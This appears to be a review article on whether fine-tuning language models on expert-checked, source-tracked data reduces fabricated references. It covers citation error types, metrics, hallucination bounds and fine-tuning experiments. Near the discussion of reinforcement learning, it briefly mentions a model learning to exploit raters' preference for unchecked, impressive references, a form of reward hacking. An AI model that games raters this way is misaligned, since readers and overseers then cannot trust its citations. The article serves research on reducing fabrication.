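# Does training on source-tracked data stop language models inventing references?

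## Fabricated references and what citation-grounded data means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. When a user asks for sources, it can cite papers, court cases and books that don't exist. An obvious remedy to try is training the model on text that experts have chosen and checked, with its sources on record. Whether this could work depends on which fault it is meant to fix and on what "sources on record" means, and people are vague about both.

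### One invented reference, field by field

A paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, cites a nonexistent article titled "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments". GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found this and 99 other such references in 53 accepted papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 references by type.

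The title combines terms that appear together in this line of research. The venue, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, is a real journal, and its 2021 volume was number 32, as cited. The page range, 5600 to 5612, is an ordinary length for an article. The DOI (digital object identifier, a code that a publisher registers for one document so that links to it keep working) was also fabricated. Only the author names, "John Smith and Jane Doe", might have made a reader suspicious. NeurIPS assigns each paper three to five expert reviewers, and the names still passed review.

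Next-token prediction makes each field of a reference plausible beside the others, but it doesn't ensure that they all belong to the same document. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how a model picks author names, venues and technical terms that are highly probable for a research area and combines them. DOIs are the hardest field to get right. A model can partly guess a title from the topic, but almost nothing else in the reference predicts the last digits of a DOI, so the model has to have memorised them. Consistent with this, earlier measurements summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) show that when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often.

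Ansari argues that a hurried reviewer checks one thing at a time: whether the title suits the subject, whether the names are familiar, or whether the link opens. Some of the hundred references pass the link check because their preprint number opens a real paper, though one with a different title and authors. Ansari also reports that all hundred had at least two faults, but this means little because the coding scheme gave each reference a primary and a secondary fault from the start. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) provides better evidence from a trial of a checking program. Among references that conference chairs had already flagged as fabricated, those the program caught had an average of 2.24 different kinds of error.

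### Four ways for a citation to fail

The most obvious failure is the *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist. A search in bibliographic databases will usually expose it, but some databases also list works that do not exist. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay investigated a non-existent article credited to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Google Scholar listed it with 43 citations, because Google Scholar creates placeholder records for cited works it cannot find. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it returned a claim that the article existed and a link to a page that only cited it. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so a person may have made the original mistake, although Tay has doubts about the dates. Williamson has described how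 the false reference spread, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

A reference to a real work with wrong details is harder to classify. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) found one in the computing-education literature that gives the correct title, venue and DOI of an article on AI code generation but credits it to three well-known researchers who had no part in it. From 113,588 references in papers published since 2021, they picked out 464 suspicious ones and searched for them by hand. Of the 30 that contained plainly invented information, 13 were entirely invented and 17 attached false authors, and sometimes a false venue or year, to a real title.

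Wholly invented references make up a larger share of other collections: 66 of Ansari's 100, and 40 of 72 published cases in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for citation checkers that draws partly on the same GPTZero list. Differences in search method probably explain some of the gap. Nearly half of Denny and colleagues' candidates came from a list of references whose titles matched a real paper but whose authors did not, whereas GPTZero's tool flags references it cannot verify anywhere.

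Where wrong details end and invention begins is a matter of convention. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, tell of the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who could not recognise a reference to his own work in a dental journal. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, and one could call it a garbled citation of the preprint or a new invention. Automatic checkers need a rule for such cases. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compare each reference with the nearest records in two scholarly databases and compute a score:

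*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

The variables *t*, *a*, *y* and *v* run from 0 to 1 and measure agreement of title, authors' surnames, year and venue. A reference that scores 0.85 or more counts as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything between as unresolved. The reference with the three wrong authors would score 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, which makes it unresolved. Denny and colleagues count it as hallucinated. *CiteAudit* (2026), another test set, would also do so if a second field were wrong. The databases contain errors too. Denny and colleagues inspected 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's record, and in 229 of them the printed reference was correct and the stored data were wrong.

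A *misattribution* is a citation to a real work that does not support the claim beside it. A database lookup cannot detect one; somebody has to read the work. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has two documents in its input, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and one about Berlin's night life. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites both. The answer is right and both documents exist, but the night-life document does not support it. Tay calls this fault "citation unfaithfulness", which can be confusing because Wallat and colleagues reserve "unfaithful" for a different fault.

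By their definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was in the model's input, supports the statement and causally affected it. An unfaithful citation can therefore point to a work that supports the claim but that the model did not rely on. For example, a model that already has the capital of Germany from its training may write "Berlin" and then attach a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. The output looks exactly the same as if the model had used the document, so a test has to change the input. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a case in which a model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the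 cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still available.

Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. In Wallat and colleagues' experiment with one large model, 57% of citations moved to a relevant, previously uncited document after words from the claim were planted in it. That figure excludes answers in which the original statement did not reappear. Khan and Bhuyan tested a smaller model, counted every case, and found rates of 9% to 15% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on questions about web pages. Both experiments measure how easily a citation shifts. Because the altered passage now contains part of the claim, the figures are only indirect evidence about the citation in the original answer.

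### Memory, supplied documents and the stages of training

Citing from memory means producing a reference without any search or supplied document. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) calls this parametric, because what the model recalls is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can produce well-formed references even when its recall is poor. They put 144 questions to four models, now several generations old, and asked for a paragraph with five references. Their checker could confirm 38% of the best model's references. When they asked for recent publications only, the share fell to 12%, yet the model almost never broke the date limit and still filled in every field.

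With supplied documents, a user or a search system places passages in the model's input and the model cites them. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages related to the question and the model uses them to write its answer. Tay describes a strict version in which each passage carries a code, and the model cites a passage by writing only its code. Ordinary software then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored reference. This prevents invented titles but not misattributions. A chatbot that searches the open web and composes its own references has weaker protection, as the Williamson and Piattoeva case showed. Research has concentrated on supplied documents. Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that use supplied documents and 25 that work from memory. Of those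 25, 72% only tested existing models without trying to improve them.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a huge text collection more probable given the tokens before it, by minimising −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁). The result is a *base model*, which will continue a bibliography if given the beginning but has not been trained to follow instructions. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, usually by applying the same formula to only the answer's tokens. This trains the model to produce every digit of a DOI in an example answer, whether or not it could have recalled the DOI, and the argument about unknown facts starts from this point. Preference optimisation makes the answer a judge preferred from each pair more probable. In reinforcement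 learning, the model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. If the score depends only on the final answer, citation quality does not affect it. Schreieder and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning was the most common method among studies that train models to cite.

### What "source-tracked data" can refer to

Suppose a training set contains the statement that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin. The set's makers could track the source of that statement in different ways, and the differences matter because a model can learn only from the text it trains on.

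A dataset's builders might keep a *provenance record* for a statement about birds, which is a database entry with the page the statement came from, the ornithologist who checked it, the date and the licence. The model trains on the statement alone. Two datasets with identical text would produce the same model under the same training run even if only one had such records, so the records cannot by themselves teach the model anything about citing. People can use them to discard doubtful sources, give reliable ones more weight, or trace an error back to where it entered the dataset. This may make the model more accurate by improving the text, but it gives the model no practice in naming a source.

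They might instead put a *source identifier* into the training text, so that a title, code or link stands next to the sentence about penguins and the model learns to predict it. A model could learn from this which document goes with which fact, as it must to cite from memory. It could also learn only what identifiers generally look like, particularly if each one occurs only once or twice. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* mentions a finding by Niimi (2025) that the accuracy of references rises with the logarithm of a work's citation count, which fits the idea that recall needs many repetitions. Several of the projects in Schreieder and colleagues' survey treat pretraining as a necessary stage for this kind of learning. If they are right, identifiers that first appear in a modest fine-tuning set may come too late or too rarely for the model to link them to facts.

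Or they might write an *example answer that cites supplied passages*. The item then has a question about penguins, several numbered passages, and an answer with a passage number after each claim. From such items a model can learn to find the passage that supports a claim and cite its number. If the examples include refusals, it can also learn to decline when no passage helps. The numbers carry no lasting information, because passage 2 is about penguins in one item and tax law in the next. The model therefore practices a procedure, and the training adds little to the references it could recall without passages in its input. Any benefit for citing from memory would have to come indirectly, for instance through a habit of declining.

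*Citation-grounded data* means training examples that tie their claims to identified sources that support them. Text with source identifiers and example answers with citations can both qualify, provided somebody has checked that the sources support the claims. Provenance records alone are not enough, since an automatic pipeline can log the exact source of a false sentence. A seller could describe a dataset that has only these records as fully sourced, and the text might be excellent, but one should not expect it to have the same effect. Expert curation is a separate property, because an expert can approve a true sentence without noting where it came from.

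### Counting fabrications and support

The *fabrication rate* is the share of either references or answers in which a checker finds a fabrication. *Citation precision* is the share of a model's citations that support their claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. When a test comes with a list of correct sources, precision can instead mean the share of citations that are on the list, and recall the share of the list that the model cited. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses these list-based definitions.

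Take an answer with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Citations | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Both works exist and each supports the claim |
| B | 3 | The work exists and supports the claim |
| C | 4 | The work exists but does not support the claim |
| D | 5 | No such work exists |

One of the five references is fabricated, so the fabrication rate is 20% when counted by reference. Counted by answer, it is 100%, because the only answer contains a fabricated reference. Citations 1, 2 and 3 support their claims, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Claims A and B have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. If the test came with a list of ten correct sources that included only citations 1, 2 and 3, precision would still be 60% but recall would drop to 30%. All these figures would be the same even if the model had never relied on works 1, 2 and 3, because precision and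 recall measure only whether the cited works support the claims.

The way references are labelled can affect the results as much as the formula does. Saxena and colleagues had human judges mark an answer for "citation hallucination" if any citation was invented or outside the test's collection, so a real, relevant paper missing from the collection would count against the model. Unresolved references are a bigger problem. For the best model in Zhao and colleagues' basic condition, the checker labelled 16% of references fabricated and 46% unresolved. When people examined 35 unresolved references sampled from the whole experiment, they found that 16 were fabricated. If the same proportion of this model's unresolved references were fabricated, its fabrication rate would rise from 16% to about 37%.

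A model can also improve its scores by citing less. If it leaves citation 5 out of the answer in the table, the fabrication rate falls to zero and precision rises to 3/4, but claim D is still unsupported and recall stays at 50%. If it leaves out all five citations, recall falls to 0. The fabrication rate per answer is then zero, and the rate per reference is 0/0, which is undefined, although some evaluators may record it as zero.

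Across a whole test, a model can also appear to fabricate less only because it cites less often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with five references each, one of them fabricated. After fine-tuning, it gives references in only ten answers, again five each with one fabricated. The share of references that are fabricated stays at 20%, but the share of answers containing a fabricated reference falls from 100% to 10%. Reporting only the second figure would make the fine-tuning look like a great success.

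Changes in *abstention*, where a model declines to answer or to give a reference, can be large enough to matter. Khan and Bhuyan compared four models that shared a base model and received the same prompt, and the share of questions they declined ranged from 15% to 52%. Rates calculated from the questions each model answered therefore cover different sets of questions, and the model that declines most may have answered only the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues guard against part of this problem by reporting how many references each model produced. In the conditions that asked for eight, the averages were between 7.3 and 8.0, so abstention cannot explain the low shares of confirmed references there.

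## Theory: when correct training citations should help or harm

Theorists have given several reasons why a model trained only on correct references may still write incorrect ones. These reasons apply to different stages of training, so they lead to different advice about what an expert-checked dataset should contain.

### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model, such as a fabricated reference. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well must hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training data are perfect. In their setup, a model learns from *n* randomly drawn documents, each containing at most one fact, and then writes new documents without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work out an unseen one from the others. The details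 of a journal article are arbitrary in this sense, whereas arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 15 species appear exactly once in a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 15%. Similarly, the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document estimates the chance that the next document would contain an unseen fact. A model that matches the statistics of real text must assign about that much probability to unseen facts. But it can't distinguish the true unseen candidates from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

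For at least 99% of possible training sets, the bound is

*h* ≥ *m* − *c* − 300*r* − 7/√*n*

Here *h* is the share of the model's statements that are false, and *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *c* is miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model, statements are grouped so that the model gives those in each group about the same probability, and *c* measures how far these probabilities are from how often real documents contain the statements. It is 0 if they match perfectly. The ratio *r* is the number of true facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The bound also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen candidates are equally likely to be true.

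Suppose a million documents each contain one reference, and 200,000 of them contain a reference found in no other document. Then *m* is 0.20. Let *c* be 0.03, and let there be a million plausible false references for every real one. The bound gives

*h* ≥ 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.163

At least 16% of the references this model writes are fabricated, even though its training data contained no false ones. Having an expert verify all million training references would not change the calculation, which already assumes they are correct.

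"Correct" has a narrow meaning here. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, notes that a fact is anything the source of the documents can contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it writes something absent from Wikipedia. The non-existent article credited to Williamson and Piattoeva would count as a fact in a corpus that cites it. Expert checking can remove such references, but the bound describes a separate problem.

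Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their bound also works when each question has fewer wrong answers. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term of the older bound would be 300/364, or 0.82, which would make that bound useless. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364, or about 0.005. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a well-calibrated base model trained on enough data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In a revision of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would not solve most of the problem.

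### Why references should be easier than birthdays

The bound may explain little about fabricated references. Kalai and Vempala observe that people publish to be noticed, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Very recent work might be an exception. If only 1% of the million documents in the example contained a once-seen reference, *m* would be 0.01, the right-hand side would be negative, and the bound would allow a model that never fabricates. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing titles is not statistically necessary. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, because a model's parameters have to store much besides publications.

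The later papers make this second cause more precise. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts. One can use any language model to sort them, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If the model sorts a share *e* of them wrongly, then its own output contains errors at a rate of at least

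2*e* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements and *δ* is another measure of miscalibration. With the last two terms close to zero, a model that missorts 10% of statements must err in about 20% of what it writes. More or cleaner data may not reduce *e* if the model is of the wrong type. A very old kind of language model looked only at the previous two words. After "completely out of" it could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind", however many correct sentences it had read. Kalai and colleagues think something similar could explain fabricated references, since a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does.

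None of these papers measures how often references appear in a real training set, and the frequency probably differs between parts of a reference. A CV, for example, usually gives a paper's title but often omits its DOI. Kalai and Vempala prove that their bound holds separately for each type of fact, so the floor could be higher for DOIs than for titles. That would fit the finding that models get DOIs wrong most often. The link between a claim and its source may be rarer still. A paper's title might appear on ten web pages while one of its minor results appears only in the paper. If so, misattributions from memory would have a higher floor than fabricated titles.

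The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise prints "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can make a model withhold the doubtful statements that a good predictor of text would produce. Whether it does depends partly on how developers score the model.

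### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and declining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine were graded this way.

Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if

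*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Suppose a user wants five references and the model has a 30% chance of getting each one right. Without a penalty, five guesses score 1.5 points on average and declining scores 0. With a penalty of 1, the guesses average 5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −2 points, so the model scores higher by declining.

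Two OpenAI models of 2025 show how much the scoring rule can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its earlier tendency to decline was therefore a policy that an instruction could switch off, not simply a lack of knowledge.

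Stating a penalty does not guarantee that a model will apply the threshold well. The same paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. This suggests that the models misjudge their chances of being right. The mathematics shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it is harder to establish how much those scores have shaped the models people use. The authors argue that developers select data, architectures and algorithms by such scores. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

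An expert-checked dataset does not by itself change this incentive to guess. If a developer fine-tunes two versions of a model on it and keeps whichever produces more correct references, the version that never declines to give one has an advantage.

### References the model cannot recall

Fine-tuning on correct answers could teach a model to guess even if nobody scored its answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk summarised by the news site The Decoder. He described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on it. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. But if an example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the pretraining data did not contain the answer "Solo", the model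 learns to answer without a stored fact.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible outcomes in the second case. The model may memorise that one question and its answer, which is harmless but not much use for other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, each with a checked reference as its answer, and the model can recall 600 of the references. For the other 400, training raises the probability of a title, author list and DOI that the model has no basis for choosing. Because every example ends with a reference, a model that always writes a plausible one fits the pattern of all 1,000 examples, while a model that declines when its recall fails fits only 600. The table shows what different versions of the dataset would teach, assuming that the behaviour carries over perfectly to 1,000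 new questions, that the model can again answer 600 of them, and that its guesses are never right.

| Fine-tuning set | Behaviour it shows when recall fails | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 references | Write a reference anyway | 600 correct, 400 fabricated |
| Only the 600 recallable references | None | 600 correct, the rest depending on earlier training |
| The 600 references and 400 refusals | Decline | 600 correct, 400 refusals |

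Dropping the 400 unknown references removes the harmful examples, but it doesn't teach the model to decline. Developers also have to repeat the filtering for each model. If a smaller model can recall only 300 of the original 1,000 references, at least half of the filtered set is still unknown to it. If a larger model can recall 800, at least 200 of the 400 refusals train it to withhold references it knows. A provenance record would not help with this sorting, which depends on what each model can recall.

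Recall is also often partial. A model may have stored a paper's title and authors but not its DOI, so a training example that includes all three encourages it to recall the first two and invent the third. Expert curation could make matters worse, because specialists are more likely than other people to cite obscure works. Example answers written by a stronger AI model could do the same. Schulman and Goldberg both expected small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers to learn to make things up, because ChatGPT had stored facts that the small models had not.

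One reader of Goldberg's post objected that the argument works only if fine-tuning leaves stored knowledge unchanged. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, as pretraining does, so an unknown reference could become a known one. That is possible for the 400 references in the set, but it doesn't tell us what happens with references outside the set. The comparison with pretraining is not very reassuring, because pretraining itself produces models that guess. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT, an early assistant, in which models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than either base models or models trained with reinforcement learning.

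A more serious rival explanation is interference, where learning new facts damages similar stored facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that unknown facts about random codes did almost no damage, while unknown facts about realistic names did a lot. Imitation alone would not predict this difference. However, they measured only questions that the model had answered correctly before, so imitation could still explain why models invent answers to questions they could never answer. For the 1,000 references, interference would mean that learning 400 new titles garbles some of the 600 old ones.

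### What fine-tuning could still improve

The case for citation training starts with the 600 references that the model can recall. A base model may have learned a reference and still not produce it, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning can teach it to answer, which requires no new knowledge.

This benefit can occur alongside the harm from imitation. Suppose the base model gives references for 400 of the 1,000 new questions, of which 300 are correct and 100 are fabricated. After fine-tuning, it gives a reference for all 1,000, of which 550 are correct and 450 are fabricated. The number of correct references has nearly doubled, but the share that are fabricated has risen from 25% to 45%. Researchers who counted only correct references would conclude that the training had succeeded.

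Training could also teach the model when to decline. This requires some difference inside the model between recalled and invented references, and Kalai and Vempala cite several experiments in which a model's internal states, token probabilities or answers to further questions helped to identify hallucinations. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, since the people who write the examples do not know which facts the model has learned. Developers can get around this by testing the model's recall first. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested recall, removed unrecalled claims from example answers and substituted a refusal where too little remained. Their models made fewer false claims but also fewer correct ones, and refused more often.

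Schulman and Goldberg both favour reinforcement learning because it scores answers that the model itself writes. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a low one for declining and a strongly negative one for an error, which is the penalty *L* in another form. A model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so it needs some supervised examples first, and it may then overuse the phrase. The ranking method that OpenAI used in 2023 recorded only which of two answers was better, not by how much. Ranking a correct answer above declining, and declining above a wrong answer, is consistent with a penalty of 0.1 or of 9, but the larger penalty calls for much more caution. Human raters may also lack the information to check an answer. If they prefer answers with impressive references that they have not looked up, the model could learn to exploit that preference, which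 is a form of reward hacking.

The case that correct training citations help is strongest when the model is given the documents. If a question comes with numbered passages that contain the answer, the model does not need to recall anything, so an expert's correct answer cannot depend on information the model lacks. Goldberg considers supervised training very effective for such tasks. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors about a supplied text, since one can compare the output with the text and discard what does not match.

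Correct training citations should help only if the passages contain everything in the example answer. If an expert adds a true statement from general knowledge, the example teaches the model to go beyond its sources. If the expert also cites the nearest passage for that statement, the example teaches misattribution. Experts' time is better spent here on checking that the passages support the answer than on checking that the cited works exist. The incentive to guess also remains because, as Kalai and colleagues note, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds no good answer.

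### What each argument predicts

The clearest test for citing from memory would be to fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each of the three versions of the 1,000-reference dataset, then count correct references, fabricated references and refusals separately. When the model is citing documents it has been given, none of the arguments gives a reason to expect harm from training examples whose passages fully support the claims.

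| Argument | Citing from memory | Citing supplied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Once-seen facts | A calibrated model fabricates details that appeared once in training, even if experts checked all the data. Works mentioned often have no such floor. | No minimum error rate follows. |
| Guessing incentive | Models selected for accuracy keep fabricating after training on correct references. Penalties for errors reduce fabrication and increase refusals. | Models still guess when the search returns nothing useful. |
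| Imitation | Fabrication rises with the share of training references that the base model cannot recall. One dataset can help a large model and harm a small one. | Harm appears only if example answers contain claims that the passages do not support. |
| Interference | Learning unfamiliar references damages recall of similar familiar ones. | Little damage, because the answers contain few new facts to store. |
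| Bringing out stored references | The model gives more correct references to works it already knew, with no gain for works it did not. | Little effect, because the task does not depend on recall. |
| Learning to decline | Fabrications fall and refusals rise, provided the refusals in training match what the model cannot recall. | The model declines when no passage answers the question. |
| Learning to copy from sources | Little or no improvement. | Citation precision and recall rise, including on subjects absent from the training set. |

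## Controlled experiments on curated facts

If the imitation argument is right, a dataset can be entirely correct and still make a model less accurate. Several teams have tested this by fine-tuning copies of one model on datasets that differ mainly in which facts they contain, then counting the true and false claims in the answers to questions such as where a town is or who somebody was. None of the teams counted references, so their results are direct evidence on whether curated data makes a model more factual, but apply only by analogy to whether it stops a model inventing papers.

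### Sorting facts by what a model can recall

Any such test needs a way to tell which facts a model has already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short questions built from the database Wikidata. They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. For each attempt, they recorded one "greedy" answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four classes.

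| Class | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
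| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Next they fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of Unknown questions, each paired with its correct answer. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The damage depended on how long training lasted. The model learned Unknown answers much more slowly than the rest. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the Unknown answers, and deleting those questions from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and they were clearly harmful. A simple regression describes the pattern:

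accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the dataset, and *u* is the same for Unknown examples. If half the dataset is known and half is Unknown, the model is predicted to score about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65) after learning only the known half, and 36.4% after learning both. For questions about seven kinds of relation that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at answering who founded a company.

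The model was trained for 50 passes on a dataset made up only of Unknown questions, all paired with correct answers. It then correctly answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had got right every time.

With early stopping, training on MaybeKnown questions alone gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown questions alone (40.5%). Most of the gain came on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. This suggests that fine-tuning is most useful for facts a model has stored but does not reliably produce, and that a curator who kept only the best-known facts would lose some of the benefit.

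Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the Unknown answers in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. That works out to correct answers on about 36% of all questions, down from 43% when it answered everything. Nearly all the later work finds the same trade-off between reliability and informativeness.

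### Longer answers, and text the model wrote itself

A model either knows the answer to a short question or does not, but longer texts mix known and unknown claims. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied biographies, scoring them with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that a reference source, here Wikipedia, supports. The base model Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. On a test set of 183 other people, the documents raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. Lin and colleagues then trained the model on each kind of biography, expecting the more accurate kind to work better.

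| Training of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Supervised, on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on biographies from documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference, better over worse biographies from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference, biographies from documents over those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

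Training on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model than training on the less accurate ones. The difference is only 2.2 points in supervised fine-tuning, which would not be very convincing alone, but it is 18 points in preference optimisation. Plausibly, this training rewarded the model for writing as if it had documents to draw on when it had none.

Human-written answers had a similar effect on the larger Llama 2 70B. After training on 3,200 of them, the model made more correct claims per biography (21.1, up from 15.3) but also about twice as many false ones (26.8, up from 13.5). *TruthRL* (2025) likewise reports that plain supervised fine-tuning on correct answers raised both accuracy and hallucination, particularly when the model had no retrieved documents. To reduce false claims, Lin and colleagues kept the human answers for requests such as stories but used the base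 model's own answers for requests that called for facts. This cut false claims to 19.5 per biography and correct ones to 19.9, and the model followed instructions about as well as before. But it made no difference on one of their three factuality tests.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a larger comparison, using three chat models of about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The "gold" documents were human-written text from Wikipedia. The team also had each model write ten documents about every person, title or term, then split them into claims and applied one of two filters. The first used an outside checker to keep claims that the Wikipedia text supported. The second used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while it processes a claim, to keep claims that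 the model seemed to represent as true. Another language model joined the remaining claims into a paragraph, and the team used a refusal if none remained. They also matched the number of claims across conditions, since shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

These are the results for biographies from two of the models. "Claims" is the average number in each biography that the model did write.

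| Training text | Mistral: supported | Claims | Declined | Llama 2: supported | Claims | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0.0% |
| Gold | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 32.9% | 15.5 | 2.2% |
| Gold, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | No claims left | – | – |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 42.2% | 15.5 | 5.6% |
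| Own text, filtered by outside checker | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 60.5% | 13.2 | 9.1% |
| Own text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 65.9% | 12.7 | 11.9% |

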